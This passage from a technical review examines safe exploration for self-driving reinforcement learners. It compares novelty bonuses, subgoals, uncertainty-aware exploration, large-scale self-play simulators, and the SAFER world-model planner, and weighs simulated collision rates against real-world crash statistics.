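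PDMS, the Predictive Driver Model Score, runs from 0 to 1 and combines collision avoidance, progress, comfort and other measures. Here λ is the weight of the bonus and δ is the safety threshold. Training compares several trajectories for the same scene and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For example, with λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9:

| Trajectory | PDMS | Novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
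| Follow the slow car | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.93 |
| Change lanes into a wide gap | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Cut into a narrow gap | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The bonus makes changing lanes into the wide gap the best option. Without the threshold, cutting into the narrow gap would score 0.59 and still rank last, so the threshold matters little if the bonus is small.

The experiments on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving and scored from 0 to 100, show a similar pattern.

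| Reward used after imitation learning | Average PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 88.50 |
| Novelty bonus only | 88.53 |
| PDMS only | 90.19 |
| Both, δ = 0 | 90.25 |
| Both, δ = 0.3 | 90.21 |
| Both, δ = 0.6 | 90.22 |
| Both, δ = 0.9 | 90.36 |

The novelty bonus added 0.03 points by itself and at most 0.17 when combined with PDMS, compared with 1.69 from PDMS alone. The three lower thresholds gave nearly the same results because about 99% of the trajectories already scored above 0.6. The bonus did not reduce at-fault collisions, as the score for avoiding them went from 98.82 to 98.81. With differences this small, another training run might change the order.

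The bonus is also larger for new paths than for new speeds. In 1,000 scenes of straight driving, changing the expert's speed earned an average bonus of 0.04, while changing its direction earned 0.29. Sheng and colleagues consider this a strength because they don't count a different speed on the same path as a new behaviour. But braking earlier or later may be the most useful thing for the learner behind the slow car to try, and the bonus does little to encourage it.

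NAVSIM scores only four seconds of driving, or 80 metres at 72 km/h, and other traffic doesn't react to the vehicle. A lane change could pass the threshold and still put the vehicle in the wrong lane for an exit a kilometre later. The vehicle never carries out the trajectories it tries in training, so exploration causes no collisions. As Sheng and colleagues acknowledge, it also has few opportunities to learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

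### Intermediate goals for distant destinations

A novelty bonus gives no direction toward a distant destination, but intermediate goals do. SPEIS, the most successful of the learners in the corridor tests of Angulo and colleagues, trains a second network to propose a subgoal between the vehicle and its destination. The network tries to minimise

$$\max(\text{steps to the subgoal},\ \text{steps from the subgoal to the destination})$$

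If the destination is 100 steps away, a subgoal at the halfway point has a value of 50 and one at 80 steps has a value of 80, so the network selects the halfway point. Training then moves the vehicle's action closer to the one it would take if the subgoal were its destination. After training, the vehicle drives without subgoals.

The network chooses subgoals similar to states the cautious policy has visited, which helps keep the subgoals in safe areas. A collision also ends the drive far from the destination, so positions where collisions are likely seem farther from it.

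The tests with simple simulated robots help separate the effects of the subgoals and the cost limit. Each cell shows the success rate and the collision rate after training.

| Method | Point robot | Car-like robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit only | 53.6%, 3.5% | 56.2%, 4.1% |
| Subgoals only | 88.6%, 11.1% | 75.8%, 23.9% |
| Both | 92.5%, 2.5% | 74.8%, 5.1% |

Using subgoals and the cost limit together gave a much higher success rate than the cost limit alone, with almost the same collision rate. The combination also prevented most of the collisions that occurred with subgoals alone, with almost no loss of success.

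However, all the obstacles were static. In traffic, a gap that makes a good subgoal may close before the vehicle gets there. Driving systems often have some intermediate goals already, such as the route checkpoints that Xuemin Hu and colleagues include in the observations. On a long drive, it might help more to learn tactical subgoals, such as reaching the right-hand lane 400 metres before an exit. Angulo and colleagues did not test such subgoals.

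### Less randomness when the policy is uncertain

Some methods explore less in unfamiliar situations. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of SAC, which normally gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions. This version reduces the bonus when uncertainty is high, so the vehicle stays closer to the action with the highest predicted reward. The uncertainty measure combines noise in the observations, for example from fog, with disagreement among the networks that predict reward.

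The vehicle trained in CARLA for 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of simulated driving, in heavy rain and fog at night. The full system had 0.006 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.008 when the weight on varied actions was fixed, or three collisions in 500 kilometres instead of four. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 27,000 kilometres of test driving with each policy. Changing the initial weight from 0.5 to 1.0 altered the collision rate by up to 0.001 per kilometre, half as much as fixing the weight did. These rates come from evaluation drives, so they don't show how many collisions the method prevented while the vehicle was learning.

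Dong Hu and colleagues also treat novelty as a warning. Their learner hands control to an expert when its danger estimate exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls when the learner's recent predictions have been poor. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 on a familiar road and 0.2 on an unfamiliar one, the expert takes over at a danger estimate of 0.4 only on the unfamiliar road.

### Is uncertainty a warning or an invitation?

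Uncertain situations are more dangerous and more useful to learn from. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, sorted about 113,000 simulated drives by the policy's uncertainty. In the most uncertain tenth, 15% of vehicles collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 1% in the least uncertain tenth. Uncertainty was therefore a good warning of failure, but 85% of the most uncertain drives had no such failure, so a learner that avoided them all would miss a lot of harmless experience.

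The same researchers also used uncertainty to create difficult traffic for training. Half of the simulated cars earned a reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain, while the other half learned to drive among them. The table compares the resulting policy with one trained without this reward. The researchers trained both policies on Waymo roads, with no extra training for the other two datasets.

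| Roads | Reached the goal: ordinary, uncertainty-seeking | Collided: ordinary, uncertainty-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.6%, 99.7% | 1.9%, 2.3% |
| nuPlan | 98.3%, 99.2% | 9.6%, 9.5% |
| Argoverse 2 | 89.3%, 93.1% | 9.7%, 9.8% |

The difficult practice helped vehicles reach their goals on unfamiliar roads, but it didn't make collisions less frequent. Marvi and colleagues also report a combined score for reaching the goal without colliding, which is above 99% on the nuPlan roads. That is hard to reconcile with a 9.5% collision rate, so the separate figures are more informative.

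Practice also worked better after the vehicles had learned ordinary driving. The researchers trained them on it for 750 million steps before adding the extra reward, and skipping this stage lowered the final score.

Seeking out uncertainty makes sense in a simulator, where a collision wastes only computing time. It is much riskier on a real road, because a learner's errors don't cancel out when it picks the action with the highest predicted value. Qu and colleagues point out that planning with a world model favours actions whose value the model overestimates. If ten unfamiliar lane changes are equally bad but the model's errors make one look good, the vehicle will choose that one. Trying it would correct the estimate but could also cause a crash.

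The right response also depends on whether the learner lacks knowledge or the situation itself is risky. Abouelazm and colleagues use this distinction to decide when to ask for advice. With more trials, a learner can find out how its vehicle handles a wet curve, but not whether a hidden pedestrian is about to step into the road. An exploration bonus should therefore depend only on the learner's lack of knowledge, while a warning should also depend on the risk in the situation.

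COX-Q largely fits this rule, because its optimism depends on disagreement among networks, which should shrink with experience. Uddin and colleagues combine both kinds of uncertainty, which is reasonable for a warning. The bonus in *ExploreVLA* may also combine them, but for a bonus this would be a weakness. Images of a busy crossing can remain hard to predict even after the network has seen many of them, so the learner could keep earning the bonus without learning anything new.

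On a long drive, both responses to uncertainty have a drawback near the end of the route, where the learner has had the fewest trials. If it acts less randomly when uncertain, it may keep repeating the first manoeuvre that gets it through an unfamiliar roundabout. If it seeks out uncertain states, it will take more risks where its cost estimates are least reliable. An expert takeover lets it collect data there safely, but most of that data will show what the expert does.

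A learner without an expert could respond to uncertainty by slowing down instead of reducing the variety of its actions. In the earlier example with a stationary car ahead, a vehicle at 50 km/h could wait about four times as long before braking as one at 80 km/h. The slower vehicle could try several steering and braking commands and still have room to stop. None of these experiments tests this approach separately.

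## Can the dangerous exploration be done away from the road?

Most of the dangerous exploration can be done in simulation. A learner in a fast simulator can crash as often as training requires, and in 2025 one learner practised for 1.6 billion kilometres this way. But simulated road users don't behave quite like real ones, and some of the differences only show up on a real road. Companies that publicly describe their training explore in simulation and use real driving to find out what to practise.

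### 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

In self-play, a learner practises against copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) applied this to driving in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian.

Each road user starts at a random point on one of eight maps and must reach a goal that can be anywhere on that map. The maps have between 4 and 40 kilometres of lanes, so some drives are long. Random starting points give the learner practice on every part of the map, which avoids the shortage of trials near the end of a fixed route.

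The reward favours reaching the goal and keeping to the lane, and penalises collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The weights of these terms vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The learner can't observe other road users' weights and has to cope with whatever they do. The method has no shield and no limit on cost.

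In one test, a blocked highway forces several lanes of traffic to merge into one. The table shows how the network's driving changed with training.

| Training steps | Behaviour at the blockage |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Vehicles leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Vehicles avoid collisions but can't merge across several lanes |
| 5 billion | Merging begins, but vehicles in the leftmost lane usually fail |
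| 10 billion | Vehicles in the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | All vehicles get through without an incident |

Xuemin Hu and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, a tenth of the number in the first row. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because GIGAFLOW counts the steps of every road user in crowded scenes.

The full run of a trillion steps took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). At under $5 per million kilometres, it cost less than about $8,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would need 32 years to cover the same distance.

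After training, the simulated vehicles drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. For this test, the researchers reduced the random noise, let the vehicles make decisions more often and set every road user, each a copy of the same trained system, to put safety first.

They did less well among other drivers. On a benchmark built from the nuPlan recordings, the network had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, which works out to at least one collision every 7.5 kilometres. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 and blamed none on the network. Nine came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the vehicle, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights.

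On Waymax, another benchmark built from recordings, they found only five avoidable collisions that were the network's fault in 44,097 scenarios, but that is still at least one every 880 kilometres or so. Benchmark scenarios may be more eventful than ordinary driving, but a gap of more than three thousandfold suggests that the figure of 3 million kilometres depends heavily on who else is on the road.

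### Later self-play systems

Three systems from 2026 build on the same idea. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from the software company Applied Intuition that fills real road maps with random traffic. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes simulated drives that start from recorded scenes. The table gives scores, from 0 to 100, on the nuPlan scenarios in which other vehicles react to the learner.

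| System | Roads used in training | nuPlan score |
|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Eight synthetic maps, randomly distorted | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | nuPlan maps with random traffic | 94.2 |
| Xiaomi's simulator-trained policy | Recorded nuPlan scenes | 94.3 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | None | 92.1 |

Of the three learners, only GIGAFLOW's network had not been trained on nuPlan roads, so the slightly higher scores of the other two don't show that they generalise better. GIGAFLOW also beat the previous best results on CARLA routes of 1 to 3 kilometres, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation because GIGAFLOW's training maps derive from CARLA's.

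Wu and colleagues argue that GIGAFLOW lacks many situations a policy must handle on real roads, such as construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator adds these situations, and their policy got the top score on InterPlan, a benchmark that modifies nuPlan scenes to include such events.

The third system, OpenGigaflow, lets smaller laboratories do this kind of training. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) reports that it matches the original training recipe on one GPU. Its learners train only on CARLA maps and come close to the best published results on benchmarks they never trained on.

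Xiaomi's training is fast but consists of short drives. Each update runs 196,608 worlds in parallel for 110 steps, at five steps per simulated second. Over 2,400 updates, this produces up to 330 years of driving in 21 hours, but each drive lasts at most 22 seconds. During training, the policy also receives goal points from the recording that mark where it should be in the near future, so it doesn't have to infer that an exit in a kilometre requires a lane change now.

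The policy that explores in this simulator couldn't drive a car by itself, because it reads the exact positions of other road users. Xiaomi therefore trains a second network to produce similar trajectories from camera images. This network learns from recorded images and never explores, which removes the danger but brings back the weaknesses of imitation learning.

### Are safe exploration methods still needed when crashes are free?

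There is little reason to prevent crashes when training in a fast simulator, because they do no damage and provide useful training data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard up to 80% of their training samples because the network soon learns almost nothing from ordinary driving. A learner that avoided danger from the start would produce fewer useful samples.

The highway experiments of Krasowski and colleagues support the same conclusion, since adding a shield only after training prevented collisions just as well as training with one.

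Learning from simulated crashes can also replace hand-written rules about danger. After training, GIGAFLOW's value network, which predicts future reward, gives low values to taking a sharp corner too fast or to standing in front of a moving car. The network learned from experience to make the kind of distinction that Xuemin Hu and colleagues wrote as rules for feasible states.

This weakens the case for using safe exploration to get a better policy out of a simulator. Xuemin Hu and colleagues, and Li, Kooij and Spaan, all compared their learners after a tiny fraction of GIGAFLOW's training steps. A more useful comparison would give the unprotected learner as many steps as the same money can buy.

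However, simulators can run through crashes this quickly only when they leave out the camera images. According to Wu and colleagues, simulators that render realistic images run at tens of frames a second. At 30 frames a second, a trillion steps would take a single simulator more than 1,000 years. A learner that explores directly from camera images gets far fewer trials, so methods that learn more from each trial still matter.

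Limiting harm during training matters for its own sake only when the harm is real, but a cost limit is still useful in a simulator for finding the right penalty for the finished policy.

### Why does a planner prefer the actions it misjudges?

A learner can also try out actions in a world model, where a crash is only a prediction. The planner uses the model to predict the results of many possible actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted value, so it tends to favour actions whose value the model overestimates.

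Qu and colleagues prove this even for a model whose predictions are right on average for every single action. Let J be the predicted value of an action and J* its true value, â the planner's choice and a* the action that is really best. The planner picks the highest prediction, so J(â) is at least J(a*). On average, J(a*) equals the true value J*(a*). Subtracting the true value of the planner's choice gives

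$$\mathbb{E}[J(\hat a)-J^*(\hat a)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[J^*(a^*)-J^*(\hat a)]\ \ge\ 0$$

The left side is the average overestimate of the chosen action, and the middle is the average loss from not choosing the best one.

In the example with the slow car, suppose following it is worth 10 and squeezing into a narrow gap is worth 8. The training data contain plenty of car-following, so the model predicts 10 correctly. They contain few narrow gaps, so the model's prediction for the gap is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. Half the time, the model predicts 12 and the planner chooses the gap. Averaged over both cases, the planner overestimates the value of its choice by 2 and loses 1 compared with always following.

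Searching over more actions makes the overestimate larger. Suppose all the actions are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated action is then overestimated by about 1.5 on average when there are 10 actions, and by about 2.8 when there are 270.

One defence is to depart from the usual action only for a clear gain. *DriveZero* describes a Xiaomi policy that can compare up to 64 actions by simulating the next second, and that switches only if the alternative's predicted value is higher by a fixed margin. This raised its average score over six sets of nuPlan tests from 93.0 to 93.6, but its score on the hardest scenarios with reactive traffic stayed at about 89.2. The margin prevents switches caused by small errors in the predicted values, but not those caused by large errors.

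### SAFER learns from other drivers' crashes

Another defence is to put bad driving into the training data, so that fewer of the planner's options are unfamiliar. SAFER, the system of Qu and colleagues, gets this data from other simulated drivers. Thirteen half-trained versions of a reinforcement learner drive in CARLA with random noise added to their actions. An expert also drives, and a script sometimes makes it brake late or stay stopped when it should set off. The script delays braking only if the vehicle can still stop in time, so the expert's next action is still worth learning from.

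Each drive continues until a collision or another violation ends it. The first set of recordings lasts about 613 hours and contains 30,566 collisions. Every step of a recording includes the action the expert would have taken and the expert's estimate of how good the situation was. The model can therefore learn both the consequences of a mistake and how to recover from it, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner learns only the consequences from a crash.

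The world model predicts the next 1.6 seconds, and one part of it, the risk head, estimates the probability that a collision has happened by each step. Drivers in the recordings brake hard mostly when they are already in danger, so the risk head could learn to treat braking as a cause of collisions. During training, the algorithm therefore adds extra braking to each recorded action sequence and penalises the risk head if its estimate rises.

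Every tenth of a second, the planner scores 270 action sequences:

$$\text{score}=\text{predicted return}-50\times\text{average collision probability over the next 1.6 s}$$

The predicted return includes an estimate of how good the final position is, so the planner partly accounts for what happens after 1.6 seconds. If the model predicts with certainty a collision halfway through, the average collision probability is 0.5 and the sequence loses 25 points. In one recorded case, a vehicle was approaching a car at 8.7 metres a second. The planner's braking plan scored 48.5, while the actions of the recorded driver, who hit the car 1.6 seconds later, scored 38.2.

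In the last stage, the planner drives in the simulator for another million steps, or about 28 hours, and the algorithm updates the model with the results. SAFER's own crashes happen in this stage. At its average speed in the later tests, it would drive about 330 kilometres and, at the collision rates below, collide very roughly 100 to 140 times.

That is small compared with the 30,566 in the recordings, but SAFER mostly moves the failures to other learners. The expert is itself a reinforcement learner that had trained for 11.8 million steps, and the half-trained drivers had trained for up to 4 million. Even without added mistakes, the expert had 1,669 collisions in 278 hours of driving, or one every ten minutes.

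### What did each part of SAFER contribute?

Qu and colleagues tested each stage on 76 CARLA routes of 0.5 to 4.9 kilometres. The first row shows a policy that copies the expert's actions without planning. Each later row adds something to the planner, except the row for motion predictions only, which is an alternative to the full online updates below it.

| Version | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Fixed objects hit per 100 km | Route completion |
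|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 27.9 | 19.5 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Planning without the risk term | 31.7 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| With the risk term | 28.3 | 12.7 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Online updates, motion predictions only | 22.7 | 14.7 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Full online updates | 20.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| More pedestrian data, then retraining | 16.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Planning alone didn't make driving safer. It led to slightly more collisions than copying the expert, though the difference is within the variation between tests, and it ran more than four times as many red lights. This is what one would expect from a planner that favours actions whose value it overestimates. Adding the risk term cut collisions with pedestrians by more than a third.

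The online updates helped most when they covered the reward and risk estimates as well as the motion predictions. Updating only the motion predictions reduced collisions with vehicles but not with pedestrians. Total collisions per 100 kilometres fell from about 48 in the first row to about 22 in the last.

A route completion of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of drives went well. The final version completed 62% of its routes without a collision.

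The online stage also seems to help only in places where the planner has practised. It raised the driving score by 0.07 on routes in the four training towns, but not in the two towns that supplied no training data. If this holds in general, a vehicle would need practice for each new city.

The risk head was much better at recognising other drivers' crashes than those of the final system. On recorded collisions, it put the probability of a crash above 50% in at least 95% of cases from one second before the impact. Before the final system's own collisions, it did so in only 4% of cases with vehicles and 5% with pedestrians. The planner avoids most of the crashes that the risk head predicts, so the crashes that still happen are mainly those the risk head misses. Testing such a network on recorded crashes can therefore greatly overstate how well it will protect the vehicle that relies on it.

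The staged failures may also matter more than the rest of the design. Qu and colleagues trained DreamerV3, an existing method that learns in a world model, on the same recordings without the expert's labels. Its driving score of 0.82 was not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80, and it hit 1.1 pedestrians per 100 kilometres, a fifth of SAFER's rate.

In MetaDrive, SAFER earned more reward than DreamerV3. However, it crashed in 18.6% of drives in recorded traffic, compared with 15% to 16% for the three methods that generated or selected difficult scenarios for the learner to practise.

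### What does simulated traffic get wrong?

A network that trains by driving among copies of itself can develop habits that work only with those copies. When two cars meet at a narrow gap, for example, they might learn that the faster one goes first, a rule a human driver wouldn't know. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". They add 30 minutes of human driving to the training and penalize the policy for straying from it. Comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours, or 2,500 times as much. Their policies coordinated with recorded human drivers that they had not trained on.

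Replayed traffic preserves human driving habits but does not react to what the vehicle does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay.

Replay can also make unusual driving look safer than it is. In Xiaomi's simulator, a road user who appears later in the recording enters the scene only if the learner is within 5 metres of where the recorded car was at that moment. This prevents cars from appearing on top of the learner. But a learner that changes lanes early and gets 10 metres ahead of the recorded car meets no newly arriving traffic until it is back within 5 metres of the recorded position. A learner that strays further from the recording may therefore meet less traffic.

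Benchmarks can hide such problems because they use similar traffic. Xiaomi's team found that self-play improved its nuPlan results only slightly. It attributes this to the benchmark's background cars, which use a simple car-following formula and so don't reward more natural interaction. The team still uses self-play for the policy it deploys in the real world.

A planner can also outscore humans on a benchmark without being safer. On NAVSIM, Xiaomi's camera-based planner scored 95.3 and the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. The planner scored higher on progress (92.5 against 87.5) but lower on collision avoidance (99.2 against a perfect 100). NAVSIM's drives last only four seconds, and the vehicle can't replan during them, according to KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by one of the groups behind the benchmark. The scores therefore can't show how often the planner or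 the humans would crash on a long drive.

Sensors add another gap between simulation and the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues left out most of the perception system and say that sensing needs much closer modelling before anyone can build their results into a real vehicle. KE:SAI plans to use a research car to study sensor noise and calibration. It is also organising a challenge in a simulator that has realistic images and responds to the driving system's actions.

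### How do simulated collision rates compare with road crashes?

SAFER has 22 collisions per 100 kilometres, or one every 4.5 kilometres. The figures for human drivers below come from two 2023 studies that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite.

| Driver | Distance per event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER in CARLA | 4.5 km | Any collision |
| Human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | 24,800 km | Crash |
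| Human drivers in the United States | 829,000 km | Police-reported crash |
| GIGAFLOW among careful copies | More than 3 million km | Incident |

SAFER collided about 5,500 times as often as the San Francisco drivers crashed. The comparison is very rough. The two human figures differ by a factor of 33, partly because the police never hear about many minor crashes. SAFER also averaged only 12 km/h, including stops, so some of its collisions may have been light contacts.

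CARLA also creates collisions that a real driver would rarely face. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their network there, about a fifth of its infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to the vehicle's attempt to avoid them. But the simulator gave SAFER a bird's-eye view with the exact positions of nearby road users, which no real car has.

The test is also too short to establish a low crash rate. SAFER's final version drove only about 300 kilometres, judging by its number of collisions. Even if it had had no collisions over that distance, its true rate could have been one per 100 kilometres. A vehicle would have to drive about 74,000 kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than the San Francisco drivers.

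Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) without a human driver by August 2026, and the company says its safety data show that they make roads safer in the cities it serves. That distance alone doesn't give a crash rate for the table. But at SAFER's rate, cars driving that far would have had about 70 million collisions, so differences in definition can't explain most of the gap between a research planner in CARLA and a system in service.

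### Learning on real vehicles

A few researchers have trained a real car by reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve taught a car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver had to take over. Each takeover ended the trial, so the car could make mistakes without crashing. The driver could always step in soon enough because the task was limited to a single lane with no traffic.

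In 2023 Zhong Cao and colleagues used a different safeguard in their confidence-aware reinforcement learning. Their vehicle keeps an ordinary driving policy as a baseline and uses the learned policy only where the data give enough confidence that it does better. This is meant to ensure that more training never makes the vehicle drive worse than the baseline. They tested the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. The safeguard also limits exploration, because data on any manoeuvre the baseline never tries must come from somewhere else.

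More recent company accounts describe exploration in simulators. Waymo says that simulation with reactive traffic makes reinforcement learning possible and lets it find rare events before its cars meet them on the road. An automated critic looks for poor driving in the millions of miles that its cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. On the road, a separate validation layer checks every trajectory that the driving system proposes and blocks those that would break a limit or risk a collision. This layer acts as a shield, but the policy it checks has already done its dangerous exploration in simulation.

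Zhang, Biswas and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi take a similar view. Their paper *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* calls it expensive and unsafe to collect rare situations deliberately on the road. Their method trains a teacher to create simulated situations that it can handle but the student can't. Requiring the teacher to succeed rules out situations where a crash is unavoidable, which would teach the student little.

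Qu and colleagues suggest using a proving ground with a safety driver to collect recoverable failures, which an expert could label. Late braking would be easy to stage there, but collisions would be hard, and SAFER's risk head needs recorded collisions to learn from. Tests with soft dummy cars and pedestrians could provide some, but hardly the tens of thousands in the CARLA recordings, so the risk head would probably still have to learn mainly in simulation.

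Some errors in a simulator will therefore show up only in ordinary traffic, and rare ones take a long time to find. If an error causes one crash every 100,000 kilometres, a fleet has to drive about 300,000 kilometres for a 95% chance of encountering it. Engineers can then recreate the situation in the simulator, where the learner can practise it as often as necessary, but the first crash will already have happened on the road unless a safety driver or a shield prevented it.
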